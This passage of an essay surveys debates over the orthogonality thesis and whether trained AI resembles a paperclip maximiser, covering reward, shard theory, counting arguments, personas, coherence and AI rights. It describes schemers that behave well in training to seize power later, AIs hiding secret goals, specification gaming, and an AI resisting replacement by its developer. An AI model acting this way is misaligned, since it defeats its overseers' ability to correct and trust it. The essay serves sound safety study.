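Even if all three of Häggström's claims are true, people are safe only if the moral facts favour their survival. Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality is to create as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that knew and acted on this would have a strong reason to turn human brains, which produce pleasure inefficiently, into hedonium. Häggström reports Bostrom's suggestion that people who could still choose the machine's values compromise by letting it convert almost all of the accessible universe while keeping the Milky Way for everyone else.

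*Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book, calls the step from moral belief to action the "motivating belief objection". The simplest reply is Hume's view that no belief moves anyone without a desire. But Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, prefers not to depend on Hume, and gives three ways a superintelligence could keep a pointless goal even if some beliefs do motivate. It might want paperclips strongly enough to override a moral belief. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the belief. Or it might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to what humans call beliefs and desires.

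Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He argues that an agent could have all of this and still lack another faculty it would need to comprehend moral facts. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be superb at planning.

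*The domain of orthogonality* objects that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they rule out a large part of the range of goals that Bostrom wants to keep open. This must be right about some combinations of intelligence and goals, since no agent could then understand morality fully and be completely unmoved by it. A paperclip maximiser could then exist only if it overrode a moral pull or had never understood morality. In the second case it would have the kind of blind spot that Yudkowsky says a maximiser doesn't need. But it might still make almost as many paperclips, because it could predict how people's moral beliefs will affect what they do, much as an atheist can predict when Catholics will go to Mass.

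### What follows if no superintelligence could want paperclips

Armstrong leaves moral realism aside because nobody can currently settle it by experiment. He argues instead that anyone who thinks no efficient agent could have a particular goal, such as making paperclips, must accept several other claims. They must believe that a human society with huge resources and a million years would fail to build such an agent, that any alien society would fail too, and that no course of evolution or reinforcement learning could produce one. Since a rich human society that made paperclips effectively would itself be an efficient agent with that goal, they must even believe that no such society could do so, however badly it wanted paperclips. Armstrong thinks this last claim contradicts everything known about human nature. A critic could reply that the society would probably want paperclips only as a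 means to something else, but it is hard to see why that would make it so much better at producing them.

A more cautious critic might accept that such agents are possible but predict that every superintelligence humans design will end up with one of a few goals. Armstrong thinks this sounds plausible only because of how people word it. The claim that "all human-designed rational beings would follow the same morality" seems reasonable, but it seems ridiculous when reworded as "all human-designed superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task". He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Designers who knew that their machine's goals were likely to drift would also do everything they could to prevent it. Armstrong asks why, if they failed, the goals of different machines would converge rather than scatter.

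His best argument uses an *Oracle*, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions accurately. Suppose someone connects one to an AI of ordinary human ability that wants paperclips. The second AI thinks of some plans, asks the Oracle how many paperclips each would produce, and carries out the plan that would produce the most. The combined system is a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, although the part that wants paperclips is no more intelligent than a person.

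A believer in convergence can reply that an Oracle intelligent enough to answer would be moral enough to refuse or lie. Armstrong points out that every superintelligence must predict the results of its own plans, whatever it wants. His opponents would have to say that only machines with certain goals can have this general skill, and that they would lose it if their goals changed. This could be true, but nobody has explained how.

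Armstrong admits that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, since an agent that wants to be stupid, for example, won't stay intelligent for long. For AIs that people could build, he says his arguments make the thesis more likely but don't prove it, and he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains goals very little.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse people who worry about AI of using one word for two things. They set out the standard argument as follows:

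1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if each is read charitably. In the first, "intelligence" means *general intelligence*, a greater degree of the broad ability humans have. In the second, it means *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

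Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with chess. A real chess program computes only moves in the game. The program in stories about AI risk realises that it needs electricity and computing power, then that it would be safest to kill everyone who might interfere. A human player can also think beyond the board. An adult playing a small child may remember that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think about its power supply would not also question whether winning matters so much.

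They then imagine a vastly improved Go program and list the thoughts it seems able to have under the standard argument. It can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but apparently can't think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." They write that the line between the two thoughts "seems to be arbitrary".

Häggström replies that the machine can think every supposedly inaccessible thought on the list, but will accept only the true ones. A more intelligent machine is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. One thought on the list is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. This is false for a machine whose utility is the number of games it wins, because the killing has zero utility if the number of wins stays the same. Another is that stabbing a human hurts them and so should be avoided. The machine could accept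 that stabbing hurts humans and see no reason to avoid it.

Müller and Cannon presumably meant these statements in an objective sense that doesn't depend on the machine's goal. If so, they need the moral realist's three claims after all.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable terminal goal of this kind, which is part of what his critics doubt.

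The main evidence on Müller and Cannon's side is that humans reconsider their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and act on the result. This shows that general intelligence can go with such reflection. However, according to Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, an opponent of orthogonality needs to hold that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain which final goals a system has. Häggström suggests that humans reconsider their goals because they don't know clearly what they want, so they try one aim after another until something suits them. A machine with a definite goal would have no need to do this.

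People can define intelligence to exclude a machine that never questions its goal of making paperclips, as some do, but the definition doesn't make the machine safer. In the ore example, the machine seizes the ore however people define intelligence. Armstrong would be content to speak of "efficiency" instead. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people design or use it badly, though they don't think such AI would be general superintelligence.

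Changing the word doesn't fully answer critics, because it assumes that such an efficient machine can exist. They doubt that a machine could understand the world well enough to escape human control without also coming to question its goal. Armstrong's Oracle is a better answer because it describes how to connect that understanding to a goal that did not come from it.

### What counts as a paperclip?

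In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) describes how understanding could change a machine's goals. He begins by pointing out that "maximise paperclips" is vague. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a paperclip counts if it is only 20 nanometres long, if it is so flimsy that it would snap at once, or if there is no paper left to clip and nobody to clip it. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine will have to work out part of its terminal goal for itself.

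It may seem impossible for a machine to learn what its goal is, because it must compare possible goals with some standard, and that standard would then seem to be its real goal. Petersen's solution is to use coherence as the standard. The machine looks for the version of its goal that fits best with its other aims and with what it knows about the world, and it can revise any of these. He thinks people do this too. When Scrooge comes to value cheer over money, it seems misleading to say that he always had the same goal and only found a better way to reach it.

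Coherence alone won't make an agent good. Petersen accepts the philosopher Allan Gibbard's point that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent. But he thinks coherence rules out some goals, including indifference to what happens to oneself on future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a woman with this indifference, Hortense, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that Bostrom was too quick to call such an agent a superb planner. A paperclip maximiser doesn't have this problem, because its goal stays the same from day to day.

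Petersen next considers who the machine takes itself to be. A planner relies on its future selves to pursue its goal. Software can copy and alter itself so easily that there may be no clear difference between a future self and a descendant. Such agents share a "teleological thread", Bostrom's term for a process identified by its goal rather than its body or memories. Petersen argues that the thread also extends back to the people who built the machine. To discover its own goal, the machine will consider why they wanted paperclips, and will settle on making useful ones. But no sharp boundary separates its makers' goals from other people's. The machine will therefore look for the goal that fits best with everyone's, and Petersen thinks such reasoning is plausibly just what ethics is.

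The weakest step in the argument is from caring about successors to deferring to makers. A paperclip maximiser cares about its successors because they will make paperclips. Deferring to its makers' wishes would not lead to more paperclips unless the makers still had some power over it. Doubts about where one person ends and another begins may trouble a selfish person, who has to explain why their own future matters more than a stranger's. The maximiser gives its own future no special weight, so it has no self-concern to extend to others.

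Petersen's argument works much better for a machine that is unsure of its goal and treats its makers' intentions as evidence of what that goal is, which is a good reason to try to build one. Yudkowsky worries that training will instead leave a machine with some goal of its own and no reason to ask its makers about the details. Petersen accepts that somebody might specify a paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, and that if so simple a goal could drive a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble". He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical.

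### Goals that shift without improving

Greater intelligence might also change an agent's goals without making them better. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, proposed a view of this kind in 2024 and called it the *obliqueness thesis*. She thinks that goals tend to change with intelligence but don't all end up in the same place. She rejects both the orthogonal view, that an agent could become far more intelligent while its goals stayed exactly the same, and the diagonal view, that all agents would approach the same goals as they became more intelligent.

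One of Taylor's reasons is that agents define their goals using their concepts, and more intelligent agents revise their concepts. "Paperclip" is a natural category for a mind at about the human level, but a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics may find no obvious counterpart to it and would have to decide which arrangements of matter count as paperclips. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating an old goal into new concepts.

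Another reason is that beliefs and values are hard to separate. Suppose one agent thinks that rain and sunshine are equally likely and cares equally about what happens in either. A second agent thinks the chance of rain is one in three, but cares twice as much about what happens if it rains. Both agents give rain and sunshine equal weight in their decisions, so they will make the same choices, and nobody could tell from their behaviour which has which beliefs. If beliefs change as an agent becomes more intelligent, Taylor doubts that there will always be a separate set of values that stays the same.

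Taylor also points out that an unintelligent agent can't do the calculations of a full expected utility maximiser. More intelligent agents tend to have more consistent preferences, partly because others can exploit inconsistent ones. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where they started, with less money. This links intelligence only to the form of an agent's goals, and a desire for as many paperclips as possible is already perfectly consistent.

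The argument about concepts is a more serious challenge to Yudkowsky's strong claim, that an intelligent agent needs no special twist to keep wanting paperclips. The maximiser would want to translate its goal faithfully, but if several translations were equally faithful, its present goal might not determine which to choose. Still, the choice would be between different things to count, none of which need involve human welfare. Taylor says the thesis doesn't mean superintelligences would be good.

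Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, describes a similar possibility, in which an AI's goals might settle at one of a moderate number of points, some better for people than others. Designers would then need to find out which points are good and start the AI near one of them. This possibility lies between orthogonality, which suggests that the goals could settle almost anywhere, and the Moral Realism Tall Order, which suggests only one place.

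### Agreeing that AIs are not automatically nice

A person can reject the idea that intelligence brings good values and still think the danger from AI is small. In March 2016, Yudkowsky asked which of four statements Caplan denied. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", and that a paperclip maximiser would want people's atoms and would hide its real thoughts until it was nearly certain of victory. But he rejected the claim that AIs might well gain ability very rapidly or come to far exceed humans. He made that judgement before the rapid AI progress of the following decade. He also rejected the conclusion that unfriendly AI was a critical problem.

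Caplan called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature, including humans, is automatically nice. He thought Yudkowsky needed the stronger premise that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". He found this plausible, but only because he expected many governments to build such AIs on purpose, and he feared these AIs no more than existing un-nice governments. The prospect of AIs taking a larger role in nuclear politics even reassured him a little, given the part that human error and passion have played in it.

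Caplan is right that the premise about niceness is too weak to support the conclusion by itself. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes the same complaint, and likewise grants that Bostrom's arguments are a reasonable correction to the idea that AI is guaranteed to behave morally. But his comparison with governments assumes that AIs will be about as powerful as governments and that people will remain able to resist them. Unlike a government, a paperclip maximiser also doesn't need living citizens.

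In the comments, Yudkowsky asked Caplan whether he believed that a paperclip maximiser would not be dangerous even if it were smarter than humans, that it would never become much smarter, or that nobody would build anything so un-nice except on purpose. Caplan's post suggests that he believed the second and third. Both are predictions about what engineers will build, so a person who holds either view can still accept everything Armstrong and Bostrom say about which minds are possible.

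## The view that trained AI will not be a single-goal maximiser

A critic can accept that a paperclip maximiser is a possible mind and still think it is a poor model of the AI people build. Modern systems get their goals from training, and several researchers have argued that training tends to produce something much messier than a single-goal maximiser.

### What reward does to an agent

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that people should not expect training to produce an agent that wants its reward. Reward is a number, and an agent that cared only about making it as large as possible would be a single-goal maximiser, different from a paperclip maximiser only in what it counted.

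Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. He doubts that reinforcement learning usually produces one, because he thinks "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". By this he means that the training algorithm identifies which of the agent's computations led to the reward and makes them more likely to run in similar situations.

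He gives the example of someone who eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as that the pizza shop is nearby or that seeing friends will be fun. This does little to strengthen a desire for reward itself, unless the person was already thinking about their own reward circuitry.

Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the reward strengthens habits such as grabbing any rubbish in the middle of its view. Later the robot learns what the button does. Turner asks why the robot would seize the button, since it has never been rewarded for thinking about reward. If it has come to care about clearing rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button, because pressing it would gradually turn the robot into an agent that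 cares about buttons. The paperclip maximiser refused the staples for the same reason.

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward, but they assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive. Turner points out that people don't cross the world to take cocaine, even though they would find it extremely rewarding.

Turner recalls that he was partly answering Yudkowsky, who he believes assumed in 2022 that reinforcement learning produces agents that pursue reward. But the two agree more than this suggests. When critics object that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, Turner cites evolution, an example Yudkowsky and Soares also use to argue that trainers don't get what they train for. Turner adds that selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only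 by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. This weakens the case for expecting a reward maximiser, but it doesn't assure trainers that they will get the motive they intended.

Turner limited his essay to one family of training algorithms. He accepted that AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises reward by definition, would kill its operators to secure its reward. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern countered that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

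In a later essay, Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had reasoned that an agent early in training doesn't know what reward is, so training can't strengthen a desire for it. But a language model learns about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, from text before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously make it a system's main aim. He distinguishes reward-seeking from *specification gaming*, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected answers into a program instead of making the program work. He says leading models often do this.

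### Shards

Turner and Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, built a theory of human values on this account of reward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes a *shard* as an influence on decisions, formed by past rewards and activated by particular situations. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Enough of these events produce a shard that is active mostly around friends. On this theory, a person's values are a collection of shards. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Shard Theory* adds that sophisticated shards might in effect negotiate with one another, which could explain why people act against their better judgement and why moral reflection changes what they value.

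If training works the same way on AI, the rubbish robot might have one shard that draws it towards rubbish and another, formed by penalties for collisions, that steers it around people. Neither would have much influence in an empty room. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, judges every plan by the number of paperclips it would produce, wherever it is, so it would treat even the empty room as raw material.

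Whether an agent's motives depend on context probably matters more than how many motives it has. An agent with a hundred motives that were all active everywhere could add them into one score and maximise that, but an agent that cares about rubbish only when rubbish is nearby has much less reason to make plans for the whole planet.

### Counting goals

In the ore example, an agent that respected its supervisors and a paperclip maximiser that knew they were watching would earn the same scores in training. One argument about which of them training will produce relies on counting possible goals. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives its general form: a superintelligent AI will have one of a vast number of possible goals, and only a tiny fraction of these are compatible with human survival. On this argument, we should expect the AI to have one of the other goals unless there is good reason to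 think training favours the compatible ones.

Carlsmith gave a version of this argument about *schemers*, AIs that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. An honest system needs a fairly specific goal to score well, but a schemer will behave well whatever it ultimately wants, so there are "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring honest systems.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody that uses counting to predict that practically every network will *overfit*, meaning that it will do well on its training examples and badly on anything new. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add pairs of numbers between 0 and 9,999, using only 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function that gets those 992 right could still give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008. The share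 of these functions that would get even half of the new problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet real networks learn to add.

Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do almost perfectly on their training data and no better than chance on new data. These networks were usually quite similar to the good ones that ordinary training produces. Ordinary training evidently doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the data.

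Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how one divides the possibilities. If every orientation of a die were equally likely, dice would regularly land on their corners. If the only two possibilities are that something happens or that it doesn't, everything has a 50% chance. Carlsmith preferred to argue more loosely that the possibility of a schemer deserves real weight because there seem to be many ways to become one, but he admitted that this argument was "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope answer that there also seem to be many ways to overfit.

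Belrose and Pope also question whether a trained AI has a goal in the way the paperclip maximiser does. The maximiser's goal is a separate part of its formula, so an engineer could replace the count of paperclips with a count of staples without changing how it plans. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce this separation, because a planner that can pursue any goal must store a lot of knowledge that its current goal doesn't require. They think an AI learns habits suited to particular situations, which people then describe as a goal.

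Even an AI with an explicit internal objective might not devise cunning plans. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many surgical plans and chooses the one that a second program rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. They expect that, as the number of plans grows, the system will find ones that fool the second program, such as cleaning the operating theatre constantly and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the management into cancelling all surgery. This is a fair point about where danger comes from, although patients would still not get the surgery they need.

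The parody defeats the counting argument as a free-standing proof. But it shows only that training strongly favours some solutions over others, and Yudkowsky's case depends on which motives it favours. Belrose and Pope write that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want", since otherwise nobody would pay for it. That is good evidence about how networks generalise on work people can check. Engineers can test whether a network overfits by giving it sums it hasn't seen, but it is much harder to test what an agent would do with a real chance to take over the world.

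Yudkowsky's side has no direct evidence either. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that he and Soares support their prediction of alien preferences with an analogy to evolution and offer no theory that data could test. Neither side has an account of what training favours.

### Characters learned from text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer such an account for language models in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they present the idea as a synthesis of earlier work by others. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict human text, and to do this well it has to represent the people in that text. In their example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story, the model has to represent something of what each of them believes and wants. By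 the end of this stage, it can simulate a huge range of characters, or *personas*, including real people, fictional heroes and fictional robots.

Developers then train the model further on conversations between a user and an assistant. Marks and colleagues think this mostly selects and refines one of the characters the model can already simulate. Training could in principle build new motives from nothing, but reusing the existing machinery is easier. They therefore expect dangerous behaviour to come from traits people would recognise, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, rather than from "unpredictable alien drives".

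On this view, the effect of a training example depends on what it implies about the character. Marks and colleagues offer the analogy that a child praised for bullying learns to bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. Similarly, a model that learns to write insecure code without being asked may become malicious in other ways, while one that learns to write it on request does not.

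The argument also weakens the comparison with evolution. Natural selection couldn't make early animals want descendants, because their brains had no concept of descendants. A language model has learned many human concepts before anyone tries to shape its motives. In the LessWrong discussion of *The persona selection model*, one contributor suggests that a model distinguishes sandwiches from other things much as people do, and that where it differs over a word like "virtuous", people probably differ too. As Yudkowsky insists, understanding kindness doesn't make an agent kind, but it is easier to train an agent to be kind if it already has the concept.

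In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, draws on this research and rejects the assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". In his view they inherit a vast range of humanlike motives from text. Further training can also teach a model how to go about its work, so that it doesn't have to derive every method, including seizing power, from the goal alone. Readers of *On the Adolescence of Technology* argued about whether Amodei was attacking a straw man. His description fits the paperclip maximiser well but Yudkowsky's own views less well, since Yudkowsky has said he wouldn't be shocked by AI goals far more complicated than human ones.

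Humanlike motives aren't necessarily safe, and Amodei gives several ways they could go wrong. An AI might decide that humanity deserves to die for what it does to animals. It might conclude that it is playing a video game whose aim is to defeat all other players. Or it might have learned to want power from science fiction villains.

In one example, Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it with a remark about taking care not to reveal its secret goal, and let the model fill in the goal. The model wrote "making paperclips" and planned to keep the conversation away from the subject. The researchers find it "extremely implausible" that anything in its later training encouraged this goal. They think the model was drawing on stories about AI takeover, where paperclips are a standard example. AIs now learn how an AI behaves from human writing that includes Yudkowsky's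 illustration of a mind unlike any human one.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI's behaviour the assistant character explains. At one extreme, the underlying model is an alien actor with its own aims, which researchers picture as a tentacled monster, a "shoggoth", wearing a friendly mask. At the other, the model has no more aims than an operating system, and only the character has goals. In an intermediate case, a model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch to whichever character held their attention. The system would then pursue engagement although none of its characters cared about it.

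The persona argument is the best reason to doubt that today's assistants are secret paperclip maximisers, but it could weaken. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning without imitating human games, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from human characters. The more reinforcement learning developers add after a model has learned from text, the more opportunity it has to develop motives that don't come from those characters. Marks and colleagues had not noticed their persona model becoming a worse guide to AI behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this later training, but they think it could happen.

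### The hot mess

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) disputed a different assumption, that a superintelligent machine would also be "supercoherent", meaning far more consistent in pursuing its goals than any human or human institution. He noted that humans, who seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, change their minds, work against themselves and want incompatible things. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, or more of a "hot mess", because intelligent systems are complex and it is harder to make everything a complex system does serve one goal. A small survey of his scientific acquaintances was consistent with this idea, though he called the results only suggestive.

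If he is right, misaligned AI will look more like a series of industrial accidents than like a paperclip maximiser. It would also be easier to notice, because an incoherent agent would cause problems at every stage of its development, whereas a supercoherent agent with the wrong goal might cooperate until it could win.

Sohl-Dickstein returned to the argument three years later with a new team. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) describe a large language model as a *dynamical system*, meaning that its state changes step by step according to a rule, as the weather does. Training has to make such a system head for a target, and the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the state can vary. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French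 poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about systems that coherently pursue a badly chosen goal because developers trained them to.

However, an agent can become less coherent and more dangerous at the same time, a problem Sohl-Dickstein raised himself. He suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction of that ability it applies coherently. With invented numbers, an agent with an ability of 100 that applies half of it coherently has an effectiveness of 50, while one with an ability of 1,000 that applies only a fifth has an effectiveness of 200. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of Google, which is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, and much more capable. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* proposes asking how much influence a system has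 on its surroundings, since too much influence in the wrong direction would kill people however incoherent the system was.

Sohl-Dickstein also accepted that a sufficiently intelligent agent might examine its own behaviour and make itself more coherent. He wrote this in 2023, when AI systems mostly answered questions. In 2026, Amodei wrote that AI systems' long-term coherence increases as they become more capable, because they need it to complete longer tasks. Developers have a commercial reason to remove at least the incoherence that stops a system from finishing its work.

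### Paying to go round in a circle

The older reason to expect coherence is that an agent with incoherent preferences can lose money and gain nothing. Taylor's example was an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it starts with C, it will pay to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, which leaves it with C again and less money. Philosophers call this a *money pump* because a trader can repeat the swaps again and again.

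Arguments of this kind are known as *coherence arguments*. The example shows that an agent with circular preferences can lose resources if it acts on each preference in turn and somebody offers it the right trades. Many writers on AI have drawn a much larger conclusion, that any sufficiently advanced agent will be an expected utility maximiser, because anything else would be open to exploitation. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objected that no theorem establishes this. Some theorems show that an agent whose preferences obey certain rules will choose as if it were maximising expected utility, but they don't show that advanced agents will obey those rules. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that they will, but as Thornley points out, these arguments rely on assumptions that could be false.

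The rule he doubts most is *completeness*, which requires an agent to rank any two options or to value them exactly equally. An agent might prefer a large factory to a slightly smaller one but be unable to rank either against a forest. A trader might get it to swap the large factory for the forest, and then the forest for the smaller factory, which would leave it worse off. The agent can prevent this loss, even though its preferences are still incomplete, by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything it likes less than that.

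Even an agent that obeys all the rules of coherence may not be pursuing a goal in the ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that any behaviour maximises some score, because one can give the highest score to exactly what the agent did. For example, a robot that twitches forever perfectly maximises a score that rewards its own sequence of twitches. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

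Consistency also does not limit an agent to one simple goal. Suppose an agent in the ore example wants paperclips but also values keeping its supervisors' trust as much as 30 million paperclips. Supervision is then worth 40 million paperclips to it instead of 10 million, while the seizure is still worth 20 million, so it leaves the ore alone. No trader could exploit this agent, because it ranks everything by a single total. That total could include many more values than these two.

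The AI researcher Katja Grace replied to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that coherence arguments still matter because they describe a pressure on agents. The twitching robot has nothing to lose, but an agent that wants things money can buy has a reason to repair any preferences that waste its money. This seems right, and it applies to most of the agents that companies would want to build. But this pressure makes an agent more consistent about whatever it already wants, and doesn't give it a reason to want only one thing.

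### When the motives settle

An agent with many shards might still end up with a fixed goal. If one shard leads it to collect ore and another leads it to give the ore back, the agent wastes effort, and it could satisfy both better by working out a common policy. *Broad Picture of Human Values* starts from shard theory and argues that people could still have a stable utility function, connected with human flourishing, beneath their shifting behaviour and stated preferences. If many motives can fit together in people, a young AI's conflicting motives don't show that it will never settle on one goal. If Ngo's argument about compression is right, that goal would also be simpler.

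The agent might also defend its motives before they had settled. In a note to Turner's essay, Pope says an AI would probably still want to control the reward button, to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values. This would be instrumental convergence in an agent with neither a single goal nor a desire for reward.

An agent's motives can settle without one displacing the others, though. The agent that valued its supervisors' trust could reflect indefinitely and still have a reason to leave the ore alone. If training gives an AI some real concern for people, the AI might keep that concern after reflection or might dismiss it as a confused version of something else, and nobody knows how to predict which.

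Yudkowsky also replies that complex goals are no protection, which is the point of Soares's puppet-show parable. An agent might want paperclips, perfectly level shelves, heaps of 91 pebbles and thermometers that read exactly 40 degrees. All four goals need matter, so the agent has four reasons to take the ore instead of one. Adding a thousand more goals of this kind would not help the supervisors. They would be safer if the agent cared about people, or if its goals applied only to a particular job and gave it no reason to act outside that job. The persona argument offers some hope that an agent would care about people, and shard theory offers some hope that its goals would be limited to a job, but neither guarantees it.

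For this reason, Amodei still worries about misalignment, though he denies that it is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles. Some of the strange behaviours that training produces will be focused and persistent, and some will be destructive. He thinks a capable system whose behaviour was both could threaten humanity even without a single goal. He adds that because the simple story of a power-seeking AI is flawed, people should worry less about that story and more about behaviour that nobody has anticipated.

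## The view that agents with alien goals can still keep bargains with humans

Even if training produced an AI that wanted only paperclips, people might not have to fight it. Rival firms sign contracts, and hostile countries can keep a treaty for decades, without adopting each other's aims. Several philosophers and AI researchers think humans could live with alien-valued AIs under similar agreements. Yudkowsky accepts that an agent without sympathy might keep a treaty for fear of reprisal. He disagrees with them mainly about how long a superintelligence would have reason to fear it.

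### Neighbours who like paperclips

In *Being nicer than Clippy* ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser), Carlsmith imagines a society much like today's, except that a group of humans who like paperclips appeared in the 1960s. They are kind and scrupulously law-abiding, but they want to spend their own money mainly on making paperclips. They fill their back gardens with neatly sorted boxes of them, and the richer members own warehouses. Most people in a liberal society would say this was nobody else's business, as they would of a neighbour who collects stamps or watches bad television drunk.

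Carlsmith uses a group of humans who like paperclips to separate two worries about the paperclip maximiser. One is that it will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The other is that its values, not human ones, will shape the long-term future, which will then contain almost nothing worthwhile. Suppose the humans who like paperclips are cleverer and better organised than everyone else. They make the whole society richer through honest trade and gradually come to own most of its wealth. They never break a law, and everyone else keeps a large and secure place to live. But most of the matter and energy that humanity can ever reach becomes paperclips.

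Carlsmith thinks this would be "a catastrophic waste of potential", but he compares it to losing a race to settle empty territory, which is very different from being invaded. People may use force against an invader that they may not use against a competitor. He argues that if they treat a mere difference in values as grounds for force, they will end up with either constant violence or everybody having to want the same things.

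He also thinks people should be "nicer than Clippy" by giving some weight to what other agents want, even when it seems pointless. He thinks a human who woke up in a peaceful civilisation of paperclip makers, and was strong enough to take it over, should mostly leave it alone. He doesn't extend this tolerance to agents that want to murder or torture. But he thinks humans differ from the maximiser in this tolerance as well as in the objects they value. A strict utilitarian who wanted to fill the universe with hedonium would, like the maximiser, have a use for everyone's atoms.

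The example shows that a worthless goal doesn't by itself make an agent dangerous to live with. However, Carlsmith isn't predicting that misaligned AIs will behave like these neighbours, who respect other people's property partly because they are decent. A paperclip maximiser has no decency. He says that in Yudkowsky's picture, only ethics or hard power can make an agent respect a boundary, and the AIs have no ethics and hold all the power. Carlsmith suspects that humans and AIs will have roughly comparable power for a period, during which tolerance could have practical benefits for both.

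### An AI with nothing to lose

Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that present law gives an AI an incentive to resist humans rather than bargain with them. They consider AIs that have goals in conflict with human ones, can reason about what humans will do, and are too strong for humans to control reliably but not strong enough to win a fight without risk. In law, such an AI is its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the developer's by 40%, for example, the developer would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI can foresee this and has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to disable the police and the government, since they would take the developer's side.

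Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs, in which the AI's comes first:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

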